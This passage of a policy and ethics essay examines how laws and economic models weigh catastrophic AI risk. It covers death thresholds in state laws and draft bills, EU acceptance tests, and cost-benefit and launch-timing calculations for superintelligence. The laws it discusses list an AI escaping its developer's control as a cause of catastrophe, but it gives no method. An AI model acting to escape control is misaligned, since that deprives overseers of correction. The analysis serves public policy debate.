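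An agency that openly addressed the trade-off would have a good chance of winning in court, even without a precise estimate of the risk. In 2013 the same court upheld a rule on investment funds even though the regulator had not quantified the rule's value in preventing financial crises. The judges held that the law does not require agencies "to measure the immeasurable". In 1983 the Supreme Court had similarly told judges to be at their most deferential when an agency makes predictions "at the frontiers of science". That case concerned the chance of nuclear waste leaking from permanent storage, and it is about the closest American precedent for AI catastrophe.

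The agency would still have to give reasons for its assumptions. A few paragraphs about extinction would not support a rule that cost $10 billion a year, but several hundred pages might if they set out the competing estimates and explained the agency's choice between them.

A court that finds an analysis inadequate can send it back for the agency to try again, so losing in court does not necessarily end the rule, though trying again can take a long time. In 2016 Congress changed the statute behind the asbestos ban so that EPA must ignore cost when deciding whether a chemical's risk is unreasonable, and consider it only when choosing what to do about the risk. In 2024, 33 years after losing the first case, EPA banned the last type of asbestos that Americans still imported.

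## Numbers of deaths in frontier AI laws and bills

Congress has not passed a law on catastrophic risks from frontier AI, but California, New York and Illinois have. The California and New York laws define a catastrophe partly by whether it causes more than 50 casualties. In October 2026 the same number appeared in a draft federal bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress, and critics accused the company of deciding how many people it could kill.

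### The state laws

The California Legislature's *California SB 53* (2025) defines "catastrophic risk" as a "foreseeable and material risk" that a frontier model will materially contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage. The harm must come from a single incident in which the model gives expert help with a weapon of mass destruction, carries out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escapes control. Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025) notes that the definition excludes some risks, such as those from information that is already public.

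Because the deaths must come from a single incident, 500 separate deaths caused by a chatbot's bad advice about drug doses would not count as a catastrophe, but 51 deaths in one attack by a terrorist who had a model's help would. An official adding up deaths would treat the chatbot case as about ten times worse.

SB 53 doesn't stop a developer from releasing a model that poses a catastrophic risk. The largest developers must publish and follow a framework explaining how they assess and reduce such risks, and must send to the state summaries of the risks from models they use internally. A company that estimated a 1% chance of its model causing extinction, and that published and followed a policy of accepting up to 2%, would probably have complied.

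The version of New York's RAISE Act that legislators passed in June 2025 would have prohibited developers from releasing models they judged to pose an unreasonable risk of "critical harm", which MultiState's *New York's AI Safety Bill Faces Uncertain Fate* describes as 100 serious injuries or $1 billion in damage. The governor then negotiated changes, which became law in March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. The amended Act, which takes effect in January 2027, has the same definition of catastrophic risk as California's law, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*. This definition lowers the casualty threshold from 100 to 50, but the Act no longer prohibits release.

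Some duties depend on far fewer deaths. Under the RAISE Act, developers must also report a "critical safety incident". According to IRMI's *The New York Responsible Artificial Intelligence Safety and Education (RAISE)*, that category includes any loss of control over a frontier model that causes death or bodily injury, so harm to one person is enough to require a report.

Illinois's governor signed a third law in July 2026. It covers mass casualties and property damage from much the same causes as the other two, according to the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Show Your Work* (2026). DLA Piper (2026) considers the three laws very similar apart from audits. From 2028, large developers in Illinois must pay for an independent audit every year. The auditor checks whether a company has followed its own safety framework, so the company decides how much risk to accept.

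Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) puts the law's maximum penalty at $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, as in New York. $1 million is less than a tenth of EPA's value for a statistical life. But the fines are for breaking rules about plans, reports and audits, and a company whose model killed someone could also face a lawsuit.

### The bill Anthropic circulated

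Politico published Anthropic's draft AI safety bill on 16 October 2026. The bill would let the government block a model only if it posed a foreseeable, imminent risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or of causing more than $1 billion in damage. *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (Stanciuc, 2026) explains that the danger would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control.

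Even then, the Commerce Department could not block the model on its own. Evaluators, whom developers could pay, would have to notify the department of an imminent risk within 72 hours of completing their assessment. The department would then have to persuade a federal judge to block the model, and the judge would decide "without deference" to the department or the evaluators. The judge would also have to consider how blocking the model would harm the developer, its users and the public, according to *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach* (Hashim, 2026).

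So a risk to more than 50 people would not settle the case. A judge could find that a model was about to kill 60 people and still leave it running because, say, hospitals depended on it. Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode objected that the draft doesn't tell the judge to consider the harm of leaving the model alone. The judge would almost certainly consider those deaths anyway, but the developer's lawyers could cite an explicit instruction to consider their client's losses, and the government's lawyers would have no equivalent for the victims.

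Critics compared the draft with the FRONTIER Act, a bill that Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan introduced in July 2026. That bill would let the Commerce Department suspend a model on its own written finding of an "imminent catastrophic risk", as CFO Dive reported. The laws and bills attach very different consequences to similar harms:

| Law or bill | Harm | Main consequence |
|---|---|---|
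| SB 53 and the amended RAISE Act | More than 50 people killed or seriously injured, or over $1 billion in damage | The developer must publish and follow a safety framework |
| Illinois's law | Mass casualties or property damage | The same, plus a yearly independent audit |
| The original RAISE bill | 100 serious injuries or $1 billion in damage | The developer may not release the model if the risk is unreasonable |
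| Anthropic's draft | More than 50 people killed or seriously injured, or over $1 billion in damage, if the risk is imminent | The Commerce Department may ask a judge to block the model |
| FRONTIER Act | An "imminent catastrophic risk" | The Commerce Department may suspend the model itself |

Anthony Cimino, who leads Anthropic's federal affairs team, replied that the threshold came directly from California law. The numbers do match, but in California they determine what a company must document, while in the draft they limit when the government can stop it. Cimino also said it was probably time to revisit the thresholds, and that the bar for blocking a model can't be so high that nobody ever uses the power.

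Cimino compared the power with existing emergency powers over workplace and chemical hazards. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*, answers that weighing harms against benefits makes sense for ordinary dangers like those, but a mistake with frontier AI may be impossible to undo. He wants officials to take a dangerous model down first and argue about it afterwards. That seems right for a danger like extinction, although it would give an administration that disliked a company an easy way to hurt it. Mowshowitz takes that possibility seriously but thinks Anthropic's draft puts the company's business interests first.

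### Whether the threshold is a price

In *Anthropic Would Kill 50 Humans To Roll Out The Next AI Model*, the writer Caitlin Johnstone (2026) argues that the draft reveals "the exact value that these companies place on human life". Dividing $1 billion by 50 gives $20 million per person. She also concludes that Anthropic's executives think releasing their next model would be worth killing exactly 50 people.

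If $20 million were a price, deaths and damage would add up. Suppose a model is about to kill 40 people and destroy $500 million of property. At $20 million per life the total loss is:

40 × $20 million + $500 million = $1.3 billion

That is over the limit, but the draft would not let the government block the model, because 40 and $500 million are below its thresholds of 50 and $1 billion. The two tests are separate, and neither converts lives into money. The draft also counts a serious injury the same as a death, which would make little sense if it were meant to put a monetary value on either.

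The history of the number is also evidence against Johnstone's reading. An earlier version of SB 53 set the threshold at more than 100 people and the same $1 billion, according to an analysis for the California Assembly. Johnstone's method would imply that California's legislators doubled the value of a life from $10 million to $20 million when they changed 100 to 50. They were more likely bargaining over how many incidents the law should cover. Mowshowitz describes the thresholds as a compromise between worried people who wanted them lower and companies that wanted them higher.

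Johnstone's case is stronger when she quotes Sam Altman as saying that the world should "accept some bad things happening for the benefits of this technology". His statement weighs harms against benefits, though without a number.

### Whether it permits smaller harms

Truthdig's *AI Industry Leader Wants 50 Free Kills* (2026) presents the threshold as permission to cause fewer deaths than that. Neely (2026), in *Anthropic drafted an AI safety bill with court-enforced release blocks*, gives the usual answer that a threshold for using one power does not declare smaller harms acceptable. A hospital might tell nurses to call the surgeon when a patient has lost a litre of blood. This doesn't mean that losing half a litre is fine, because the nurses are supposed to treat the patient before then.

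The state laws fit this comparison well. A risk that doesn't meet California's threshold is exempt only from some rules about planning and reporting. Cimino says the threshold in Anthropic's draft likewise would not absolve a company of liability or restrict the government's other tools. If 40 people died, too few to meet the threshold, their families could still sue.

But the draft would also bar every other federal agency and official from suspending a model. According to Hashim, it would prevent state legislatures and courts from suspending one because of catastrophic risk, and Calvin thinks it would probably make a court order harder to get than it is now. If forty people died, their families might receive compensation, but possibly no official would have had the power to prevent the deaths.

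How far this goes depends on which other powers the government would keep. Tech Times UK's *Anthropic's AI Bill* (2026) warns against assuming that the government would have no other legal way to respond. Cimino says that the bill would not replace export controls or national security powers. The Cato Institute notes that the export controls of June 2026 led Anthropic to block its newest models for all users. If Cimino is right, the government could still stop a model much faster than under the bill, and without a minimum number of deaths, but it would be using powers designed for a different purpose.

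The threshold therefore triggers legal requirements and doesn't set a number of deaths to accept in exchange for benefits. But in Anthropic's draft it would also partly protect a company from being stopped, which makes it closer to a permission than Neely's answer implies. Anthropic has promised to rewrite the provisions that override state law, and that could matter more than changing the threshold of 50 deaths.

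### Thresholds for probability as well as severity

These laws and bills describe the risk as "material" or "imminent" without giving a numerical probability, and two judges could interpret those words very differently.

Leonie Koessler, Jonas Schuett and Markus Anderljung discuss a more exact alternative, risk thresholds, in *Risk Thresholds for Frontier AI* (2024). They use the term to mean a limit on the probability of a harm of a given severity. For example, a model might be allowed to raise the probability of a cyberattack causing a given amount of damage by at most a set number of percentage points. A company or regulator can weigh benefits when choosing those numbers and need not weigh them again for every model.

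Britain's limit for major industrial sites is a 1-in-5,000 yearly chance of an accident killing 50 people, or 0.01 expected deaths a year. If a legislature applied that product to accidents of every size, it would be counting both how likely an accident is and how many people it would kill, unlike a rule that considers only whether an accident could kill more than 50 people.

| Model | Deaths if the accident happens | Chance in a year | Expected deaths | Over 50 deaths? | Over 0.01 expected deaths? |
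|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 40 | 1 in 10 | 4 | No | Yes |
| B | 60 | 1 in 100,000 | 0.0006 | Yes | No |
| Häggström's | 8 billion | 1 in 1,000,000 | 8,000 | Yes | Yes |

A rule based on severity alone covers Model B but not Model A, although A has more than 6,000 times as many expected deaths. The combined rule correctly reverses this result. It is also better suited to the gamble, the model with a 1% chance of killing everyone. Under Anthropic's draft, a judge might agree that the gamble's danger was foreseeable but refuse to call it imminent if nobody could say when the disaster would happen. The model would then stay on the market with 80 million expected deaths.

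The disadvantage is that somebody has to estimate the probability. Suppose a regulator decides that a model may add at most 1 in 1,000 to the yearly chance of a biological attack that kills thousands, and that 50 people a year try to carry one out. If their attempts are independent, the model may raise each person's chance of success by only about:

1/1,000 ÷ 50 = 1 in 50,000

A developer would need a trial with far more than 50,000 volunteers to observe an effect that small directly, and it could not reasonably ask them to make a real weapon.

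Koessler and her co-authors therefore recommend that developers use risk thresholds to help set capability thresholds, and then rely mainly on the capability thresholds to make decisions. A capability threshold describes something a model can do, such as guiding a biology student through the hardest steps of making a pathogen. Developers can test for that with a few dozen students. They already use capability thresholds in their own policies, but often don't say what level of risk a threshold is meant to represent. Koessler and her co-authors think regulators are ultimately the most legitimate people to decide how much risk is too much.

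### The European acceptance test

The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI (2025) uses a similar method but does not specify a number of deaths. Developers who sign it must decide whether their models' "systemic risks" are acceptable. These are large-scale dangers from the most capable models, including biological weapons and loss of control. The AI Act, which the code helps developers follow, defines risk as a combination of the probability of harm and its severity.

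For each of the main systemic risks, a developer must define measurable tiers based on what a model can do, including at least one that the model has not reached. The developer then explains how it will use the tiers to judge whether each risk, and the overall risk, is acceptable. It must leave a safety margin in case its tests are wrong or its safeguards work less well than expected. If the risk is acceptable, the developer may go ahead. If not, it must add safeguards, restrict or withhold the model, or withdraw one already on sale, and then assess the risk again.

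The code lists capabilities, a model's tendencies, estimates of risk and "other suitable metrics" among the things that define a tier, but not benefits. A developer could reasonably consider benefits when deciding how much risk is acceptable, as people do with surgery. It seems harder to justify releasing a model that has already crossed that line by citing its benefits, because they don't make the harm any less likely. On this reading, a developer could not release such a model just because it was expected to prevent 20,000 deaths and cause 8,000.

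Whichever reading is correct, the developer has to justify its criteria to the Commission's AI Office, so a public body can at least see how it weighed the risk. But the developer chooses the criteria first, and a company that wants to release a risky model has a reason to set lenient ones. LawAI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* adds that the code is formally voluntary, although the Commission has approved it and plans to focus its enforcement on whether signatories follow it. The Commission can also have a model withdrawn, whatever the developer has decided.

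### Forbidding instead of weighing

In September 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act. According to Reason's *Bernie Sanders' 'Superintelligence' Ban Would Criminalize Today's AI...* (2026), it would outlaw superintelligent AI and any system with certain "precursor" traits, pause advanced AI development, and create a Department of Artificial Intelligence. The bill has not become law. Semafor had described Sanders's plan as a stricter alternative to a bipartisan Senate bill then in preparation.

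A ban like this makes a system illegal if it has one of the listed traits. Nobody has to show that it would kill 50 people, or any at all. If Häggström's one-in-a-million model had one of those traits, an official could not allow it, even though its drug might save 20,000 people.

This resembles the German court's refusal to trade lives, but supporters of the ban need not agree with that court. A utilitarian could support the ban after concluding that superintelligence would probably do more harm than good, and that officials judging each system separately would make too many mistakes or give in to the companies. Congress would then be weighing the harms and benefits once, in advance, as the Supreme Court thought Congress had done for cotton dust. A contractualist could support the ban because they think nobody should have to bear such a risk for other people's benefit.

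A ban also avoids arguments about probability, since an inspector would look for traits instead of estimating the chance of a disaster. But a list of traits that is too broad could outlaw useful systems that endanger nobody, which is the complaint in Reason's headline, while one that is too narrow could miss a model that isn't a superintelligence but can help someone make a pathogen. In November Casar called for the next Congress to give priority to a narrower ban on recursive self-improvement, meaning AI that builds better AI. Officials would still need another rule for a model that was dangerous in the hands of a terrorist but couldn't improve itself.

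## What the calculations say about frontier AI

Even if the law lets officials count expected deaths, someone has to estimate them. Economists and philosophers have published several calculations for AI. Some support spending far more on safety. Another suggests that people alive today would live longer on average if someone launched a superintelligence (an AI far more capable than people), even at a high risk of extinction.

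### What a 1% risk is worth

The economist Charles Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.’s Existential Risk?*, starts from the value of a statistical life, which American agencies put at around $10 million. Removing a 1% risk of death is then worth:

1% × $10 million = $100,000 per person

That is more than a year's output per American, about $85,000. But it pays for the rest of someone's life, so people could spread the cost over many years. If the danger comes within two decades, Jones thinks spending 5% of national income a year could be justified, depending on how much safety the money buys. He compares this with Covid-19, when Americans faced a mortality risk of about 0.3% and gave up nearly 4% of GDP, though he doesn't claim this was the right amount.

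In his model, people decide how much income to spend on lowering a one-time risk of extinction ten years away. They care only about their own lives. If they spend nothing, the risk is 1%. No amount of money can remove half of that risk, and spending a full year's national income would halve the rest:

Remaining risk = 0.5% + 0.5% × 0.5ⁿ

Here *n* is the number of years' worth of national income that people spend over the decade. Jones finds that they should spend 15.8% of national income every year. The answer changes a good deal with the inputs:

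| Inputs | Best spending each year, as a share of national income |
|---|---|
| Baseline | 15.8% |
| Extinction risk of 0.5% instead of 1% | 8.3% |
| Extinction risk of 2% | 23.2% |
| Money can remove only a fifth of the risk | 5.9% |
| A year's income removes a fifth of the removable risk, instead of half | 7.2% |
| A life is worth $5 million | 8.3% |
| One future generation also counts | 29.5% |

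Jones also ran 10 million simulations with inputs drawn at random. The best amount to spend averaged 8.1%, but it was zero in a third of the runs, because the risk was tiny or money did little to reduce it.

These percentages seem inconsistent with Jones's own value of life. Spending 15.8% of income for ten years costs about $134,000 per person. It lowers the risk from 1% to 0.67%, and at $10 million per life that reduction is worth only about $33,000. The reason, at least in the March 2025 version of the paper, seems to be that the model counts the cost of one year of spending but the safety benefit of ten. If it counted the cost of all ten years, the best amount would be zero in every row of the table except the last, where it would be about 5%. Spending would become worthwhile for selfish people once the risk passed about 2.4%. At a 5% risk, the low end of the median answers in a survey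 of AI researchers that Jones cites, the best amount for them would be about 8% of income a year.

This correction doesn't change the $100,000 figure, since that is only the value of removing the whole risk. It also doesn't show that current spending is high enough. Jones assumes that halving the removable risk takes a year's national income, about $29 trillion for the United States, and there may be much cheaper precautions.

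### A $400 billion package

In *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*, Shulman and Thornley start with particular precautions instead. They define a global catastrophe as an event that kills at least 5 billion people. They derive a risk of about 1.85% per decade from the philosopher Toby Ord's estimates for the next hundred years (10% for AI, 5% for nuclear war and 3% for engineered pandemics). On that estimate, the average American has about a 1% chance of dying in such a catastrophe within ten years, roughly ten times the chance of dying in a car accident.

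Their package includes better protective equipment, prototype vaccines, monitoring of wastewater for new pathogens, nuclear diplomacy and research on AI safety. They expect it to cost less than $400 billion over the decade and to lower the risk of a global catastrophe by at least 0.1 percentage points. Because a catastrophe might spare up to four people in nine, each American's risk of death falls by about 0.055 points:

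0.00055 × 330 million = 181,500 American lives

181,500 × $7 million = $1.27 trillion

$1.27 trillion ÷ 1.07¹⁰ = $646 billion

These inputs are cautious. The $7 million is the lowest value of a statistical life that the US Department of Transportation uses, and 7% is the highest discount rate in the White House guidance. About $517 billion of the benefit goes to Americans already alive, so the package's benefits exceed its costs even without counting future generations or foreigners. With the department's main value of $11.8 million, a 3% discount rate and a reduction of 0.5 percentage points, which Shulman and Thornley think more realistic, the benefits are over 20 times the costs.

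The estimated 0.1-percentage-point reduction in risk matters most, and it is a judgement. Shulman and Thornley ask readers to imagine a huge number of worlds that fit what we know about ours, and claim that the package would prevent a catastrophe this decade in at least one in 1,000 of them. That seems plausible, but they are far more optimistic about safety spending than Jones. In his formula, $400 billion would reduce the risk by only about 0.005 points, a twentieth as much. However, Jones considers only AI, while most of the money in the package goes to preventing pandemics.

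AI safety and governance account for at most $10 billion of the package. At the same values, that part would pay for itself if it lowered the risk of a global catastrophe by about 1 in 65,000 over the decade. An official who doubts most of the other numbers could still think a reduction of that size is likely. But none of this spending requires anyone to delay a model, so the calculation doesn't show whether a regulator should forbid one.

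### Launching superintelligence or never launching it

In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) considers whether to launch superintelligence and argues that the world without it isn't safe either, since about 170,000 people die every day. He thinks developing it is more like risky surgery for a patient who will otherwise die than like Russian roulette, the comparison critics make.

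His simplest model compares launching superintelligence now with never launching it. The average person alive today has about 40 years left. Bostrom supposes that a successful superintelligence would lead to medicine that keeps everyone's yearly risk of death at that of a healthy 20-year-old in a rich country, about 0.07%. At that rate people would live another 1,400 years on average. If *x* is the probability that the launch kills everyone at once, launching raises life expectancy when:

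(1 − *x*) × 1,400 > 40, so *x* < about 97%

Almost all of this result comes from the 1,400 years. If superintelligence added only 20 years to the average life, the calculation would be:

(1 − *x*) × 60 > 40, so *x* < about 33%

The 33% limit is still very high because a gain of 20 years is half of what people have left. With a gain of one year, the limit falls to 2.4%. To break even, the gamble with a 1% risk would have to add about five months to the average life, and Häggström's one-in-a-million model would have to add 21 minutes.

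The 170,000 deaths that occur worldwide each day also help show how large the possible benefit is. Häggström's 8,000 expected deaths equal the number of people who now die in 68 minutes, and the gamble's 80 million equal the number who die in about 15 months. But the daily toll includes people whom no new medicine would reach in time. It is a separate question whether an official is responsible for deaths during a delay in the same way as for deaths caused by AI.

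Bostrom notes that *x* can stand for the expected share of people killed instead of the chance that everyone dies. In the model, a 96% chance of extinction is therefore equivalent to a plan that is certain to kill 96% of people and give the survivors 1,400 years each. Both raise average life expectancy to 56 years. Hardly anyone would let an official carry out that plan, and the German court would forbid it whatever the average. Bostrom's calculation estimates life expectancy but does not show what anyone may do to increase it.

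### How long to wait

The choice is rarely between now and never, since developers can wait while researchers make the system safer. Bostrom assumes that the remaining risk falls by a fixed percentage each year, and that people go on dying at the usual rate until the launch. Waiting is worthwhile as long as another year of safety work saves more expected life than another year of ordinary deaths costs. If people care only about the number of years they live, the best delay is:

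*t* = (1/*r*) × ln[*p*(*m*₀ + *r*) ÷ (*m*₀ − *m*₁)]

The starting risk is *p*, and safety work reduces it at rate *r*. Bostrom sets the yearly death rate at 1/40 before a successful launch (*m*₀) and 1/1,400 after it (*m*₁). When the logarithm is zero or negative, the best choice is to launch at once.

Suppose the starting risk is 20% and falls by a tenth each year. Bostrom's formulas and tables then give these delays as he adds more considerations:

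| What the model includes | Best delay |
|---|---|
| Length of life only | 8 months |
| Also a 3% yearly discount on future years | 2.6 years |
| Also a life twice as good after the launch | None |
| Also diminishing returns to extra life | 1.1 years |

Discounting lengthens the delay because most of the 1,400 years are far away, while the danger is close. A better life after the launch shortens the delay, because waiting postpones the improvement. Diminishing returns lengthen it, because ten more years are worth more to somebody who would otherwise live 30 than to somebody who would otherwise live 1,390. Most people would refuse a coin toss that would either double their remaining life or kill them immediately, and people who would refuse it will wait for better odds.

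With all these considerations included, *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* gives the following delays for other levels of risk:

| Yearly fall in risk | 1% starting risk | 5% | 20% | 50% | 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Launch now | Launch now | Launch now | Launch now | Never launch |
| 1% | Launch now | Launch now | 4 days | 4.4 years | 31.7 years |
| 10% | Launch now | Launch now | 1.1 years | 8.4 years | 12.5 years |
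| 50% | Launch now | 4 months | 2.3 years | 3.6 years | 4.2 years |
| 90% | Launch now | 7 months | 1.2 years | 1.6 years | 1.8 years |

The longest delays come when the starting risk is high and safety research progresses slowly but steadily. Waiting achieves nothing if the research makes no progress, and further waiting soon adds little if progress is very fast.

These delays are probably too short, because Bostrom's death rate is too high for the near future. A constant rate of 1/40 gives the right life expectancy but implies that 2.5% of people die in the first year. At 170,000 deaths a day, the real figure is about 62 million a year, or 0.8% of 8 billion. Most people alive today are young enough to survive some delay. With the real rate, the first formula gives a delay of about 11 years instead of 8 months, or a little less after accounting for the aging of today's population. The change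 is smaller in the fuller versions. With discounting and a better life included, the best choice goes from launching immediately to waiting a little over two years.

The timing of a delay also matters. Bostrom expects safety work to go fastest just after developers have built a system capable of superintelligence, when researchers can study that system and use it to help them. He therefore favours moving quickly until then and pausing for months or a few years before full release, which he calls "swift to harbor, slow to berth". Tests during the pause could show whether to extend it. A much longer delay would be easier to justify if medicine found a way to slow ageing without superintelligence. If the rate of age-related decline fell by 90% within five years, a 50-year delay would expose people to no more risk of death than a ten-year delay does now.

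Bostrom warns that none of this supports a particular policy by itself, because nobody can choose the launch date. A badly designed pause might push the work into secret military programmes or less careful countries. Computing power might accumulate during the pause, causing AI to advance dangerously fast when it ended. A temporary ban might also become permanent. He is more favourable to a leading developer using its lead over competitors to take extra precautions, though he thinks the leaders are currently only months ahead.

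### Priority to the old and sick

Many people have far more or far less than the average of 40 years left to live. If superintelligence would add 20 years to anyone's life, a launch would raise the life expectancy of somebody with five years left if the risk of dying from it were below 80%. For somebody with 60 years left, the risk would have to be below 25%. The old and the sick also can't wait for the risk to fall. Bostrom concludes that a government that gives extra weight to the worst off should launch sooner than one that counts everybody equally.

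This depends on who counts as worst off, and Bostrom considers several answers. Giving priority to the people with the fewest years left favors the old and shortens the delay, while giving it to those who have lived the fewest years so far favors the young and lengthens it. He rejects the second view with an example. A 10-year-old and a 20-year-old will both die of the same disease at 30, and one dose of a treatment would let either of them reach 50. He doesn't think the 10-year-old has a stronger claim to it.

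The case for waiting is strongest if about 70 years make a full life and further years add little. Bostrom accepts that the best delay would then be significantly longer. He replies that people value old age less because it now brings illness and loneliness, which superintelligence is supposed to cure. Even now, more than two-thirds of hospital patients aged 80 or over in one study would give up at most one month of a remaining year for excellent health.

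The reply is fair, but it leaves open what giving priority to the worst off requires. Adler's method is based on whole lives and therefore favours saving the young, so it could support a longer delay than Bostrom's.

Bostrom also argues that poor people have more to gain from an early launch, partly because they tend to die sooner. But they would gain only if they got the medicine. If one person in eight received it, average life expectancy after a successful launch would be 210 years, so launching would still raise the average at any risk up to 81%. The other seven would bear the risk without benefiting, like Waisman's fishers. Bostrom sets aside most questions about who benefits.

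### Why Jones and Bostrom seem to disagree

Jones can favor spending enormous sums to avoid a 1% risk that Bostrom would readily accept without the two contradicting each other, because they are making different comparisons. Similarly, a patient can agree to a dangerous operation and still pay a great deal for a better surgeon. Jones assumes that AI will be developed and asks how much it is worth spending to make it safer. Bostrom compares launching superintelligence with not launching it, or with launching it later.

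Safety is more valuable if Bostrom's optimism about medicine is justified. If people would have 40 years left even after a successful launch, lowering the risk of extinction by one percentage point saves each of them about five months on average. If a successful launch would give them 1,400 years, the same reduction saves 14 years. A developer who cites the benefits Bostrom describes as a reason to hurry should therefore spend far more on safety than one who expects modest benefits.

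Jones has also asked a question closer to Bostrom's. In a 2024 paper, he considered AI that raises economic growth to 10% a year but carries a one-time risk of killing everyone. He found, to his surprise, that relatively large risks can be worth taking if AI also reduces mortality. But he told Stanford GSB (2026) that even a 1% probability of catastrophe would justify "economically large and meaningful" action.

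They would disagree only about safety measures that take time. At the real death rate, about 0.065% of people die each month. Even if superintelligence would have saved all of them, a month's delay is worth it if it lowers the risk of extinction by more than about 1 in 1,500. A month of testing might well lower the risk that much for a model whose own engineers are worried about it, but it could not for Häggström's model.

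### Whether future people count

Bostrom counts only people who are alive now. Philosophers call this a person-affecting view, on which an outcome can be bad only if it is bad for somebody, and people who never exist lose nothing. On an impersonal view, it is also a loss if happy people never come to exist. Bostrom leaves the impersonal calculation for later work, although his earlier writing made it famous.

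The effect of counting the future is easy to test. Suppose each living person values humanity's survival as much as some number of extra years of their own life, and suppose humanity would survive without superintelligence. Launching is then better than never launching if:

*x* < (years gained) ÷ (years left after a successful launch + years that humanity's survival is worth)

The table gives the highest acceptable risk of extinction.

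| Life expectancy after a successful launch | Humanity's survival worth nothing extra | Worth 40 years | Worth 1,000 years | Worth 100,000 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,400 years | 97% | 94% | 57% | 1.3% |
| 60 years | 33% | 20% | 1.9% | 0.02% |
| 41 years | 2.4% | 1.2% | 0.1% | 0.001% |

If AI brings the medical benefit Bostrom assumes, a moderate concern for the future barely changes the answer. That concern matters much more when the benefit is smaller. It also matters much more when the choice is about timing, because delay deprives living people of their chance of a longer life without stopping future people from existing. If people valued humanity's survival at 1,400 years, the delay in Bostrom's simplest timing model would increase from eight months to about seven years.

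Counting every possible future person equally would justify a much longer delay. If 10 million billion people might live in the future, lowering the risk of extinction by one percentage point saves 100 trillion of them in expectation, or 12,500 for each person alive today. It would then be right to wait even if everyone now alive died first. Bostrom similarly showed in 2003 that very long delays could be best if they made extinction less likely.

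Shulman and Thornley think this argument is too demanding to guide a democracy. A government that accepted it would have to impose extreme sacrifices on its citizens for tiny reductions in risk, and voters would remove it from office. Such a government might cut pensions and medical care to pay for underground colonies, or withhold new cures because the technology behind them carried a very small danger. They want officials to adopt policies that pass an ordinary cost-benefit test, and to fund things like refuges, which mainly help future generations, only as far as citizens are willing to pay.

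That is sensible advice for an official who answers to voters, but it doesn't show that voters are right to care so little. *A Non-Identity Dilemma for Person-Affecting Views* argues that, other things being equal, we are required to create people who would have good lives. If so, the prospect of happy future generations may give us a further reason to prevent extinction, though how strong that reason is remains a separate question.

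A person-affecting calculation also looks worse when an earlier generation does it. A critic commenting on *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* objects that people in the past would have had to gamble everything on slim chances of immortality, and would probably have wiped us out. For a generation with 40 years left, a 1% chance of living 1,400 years would fail Bostrom's test, because it is worth only 14 years. But a 5% chance is worth 70 years, so by that test they should have accepted a 95% risk of ending the human race, a gamble most of us are glad nobody had the opportunity to take.

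### What people want besides long lives

Even living people care about more than how long and how well they live. Another comment on *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* points out that people also want their children to be happy, don't want the world to end, and may want to live in a world they understand. Official values of a statistical life leave out similar concerns, since they come mostly from the extra pay workers accept for risks that could kill them but would leave their families alive. *The Paradox of Doom* (2025) observes that people can partly hedge against their own deaths by having children, but can't hedge against extinction this way.

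Bostrom replies that grandparents may want a later launch for their grandchildren's sake, but the grandchildren may want an earlier one to save their grandparents, and he expects these wishes roughly to cancel out. That may be true among people now alive, but it leaves out anyone who cares about descendants not yet born, as Häggström says he does. Bostrom admits that the wish for the world not to end needs a separate analysis, which he has postponed. He thinks AI could help people understand the world by explaining things better, and he notes that most people already live among devices they don't understand.

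The critic also complains that Bostrom's surgery comparison puts a utilitarian planner in the patient's place. Bostrom answers that the patient would still decide, and that working out the trade-offs can help them do so. He says he wouldn't endorse the person-affecting view as the whole truth, only as one part of a more plausible position. Häggström finds this too convenient. He argues that Bostrom is responsible for which calculation he publishes first, especially if a misaligned superintelligence might arrive before he publishes the second.

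Häggström calls it paternalism to defend Bostrom's numbers by saying that people who would refuse even a 1% risk in return for a thousand years of life don't understand their own interests. He doesn't object to all paternalism, but he rejects a kind that offers people longer lives at a 95% risk of killing them all. An official has a further reason to respect the refusal. The value of a statistical life is supposed to come from the risks people are willing to take, so an official who overrode that refusal could no longer claim to be using the public's own values.

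## Whether deaths from delay count like deaths from AI

In his calculations, Bostrom gives a death from cancer during a delay the same weight as a death caused by AI. Many people would object to that. Suppose a regulator holds a model back for a year of tests, and meanwhile a woman dies of a disease that the model would have helped to cure. The regulator may have killed her, or let her die. Or it may have done neither, because the disease killed her and nobody owed her a drug that didn't exist.

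An official who only adds up expected deaths needn't decide whether a regulator who delays AI kills people or fails to save them. For anyone who thinks killing is worse than letting die, the answer can reverse the decision. The hypothetical model described earlier would cause 8,000 expected deaths and prevent 20,000. If causing one death is as bad as failing to prevent three, the 8,000 count as 24,000, and the regulator should forbid the model. But if forbidding it counts as killing the 20,000 patients it would have saved, their deaths are also tripled, to 60,000, and the regulator should allow it.

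### A government always has some policy

The best-known argument for treating the two kinds of death alike is about executions. In *Is Capital Punishment Morally Required?* (2005), Sunstein and Vermeule start from a study that found each American execution prevents about 18 murders. They imagine a government choosing between two sets of policies against murder, identical except that one includes the death penalty. If the study is right, more people will die if the government chooses the set without it.

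Sunstein and Vermeule dispute a common argument against the death penalty, that a government which executes people kills them, while one which doesn't merely fails to prevent some murders. They think this distinction may make sense for private people, who can stay out of other people's affairs, but not for governments, which, as Goodin also argued, "always and necessarily face a choice" among policies for regulating everyone else. An absolute monarch who had written every law on homicide, for example, could hardly claim a private person's freedom not to get involved.

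Sunstein and Vermeule say the same about regulators who refuse to adopt drug-safety rules. These regulators don't intend anyone to die, but Sunstein and Vermeule doubt that intention matters much when a whole government makes the decision. They also think people neglect these deaths mainly because the victims are statistical. On this view, an official who delays a life-saving model is as responsible for the resulting deaths as one who releases a dangerous model.

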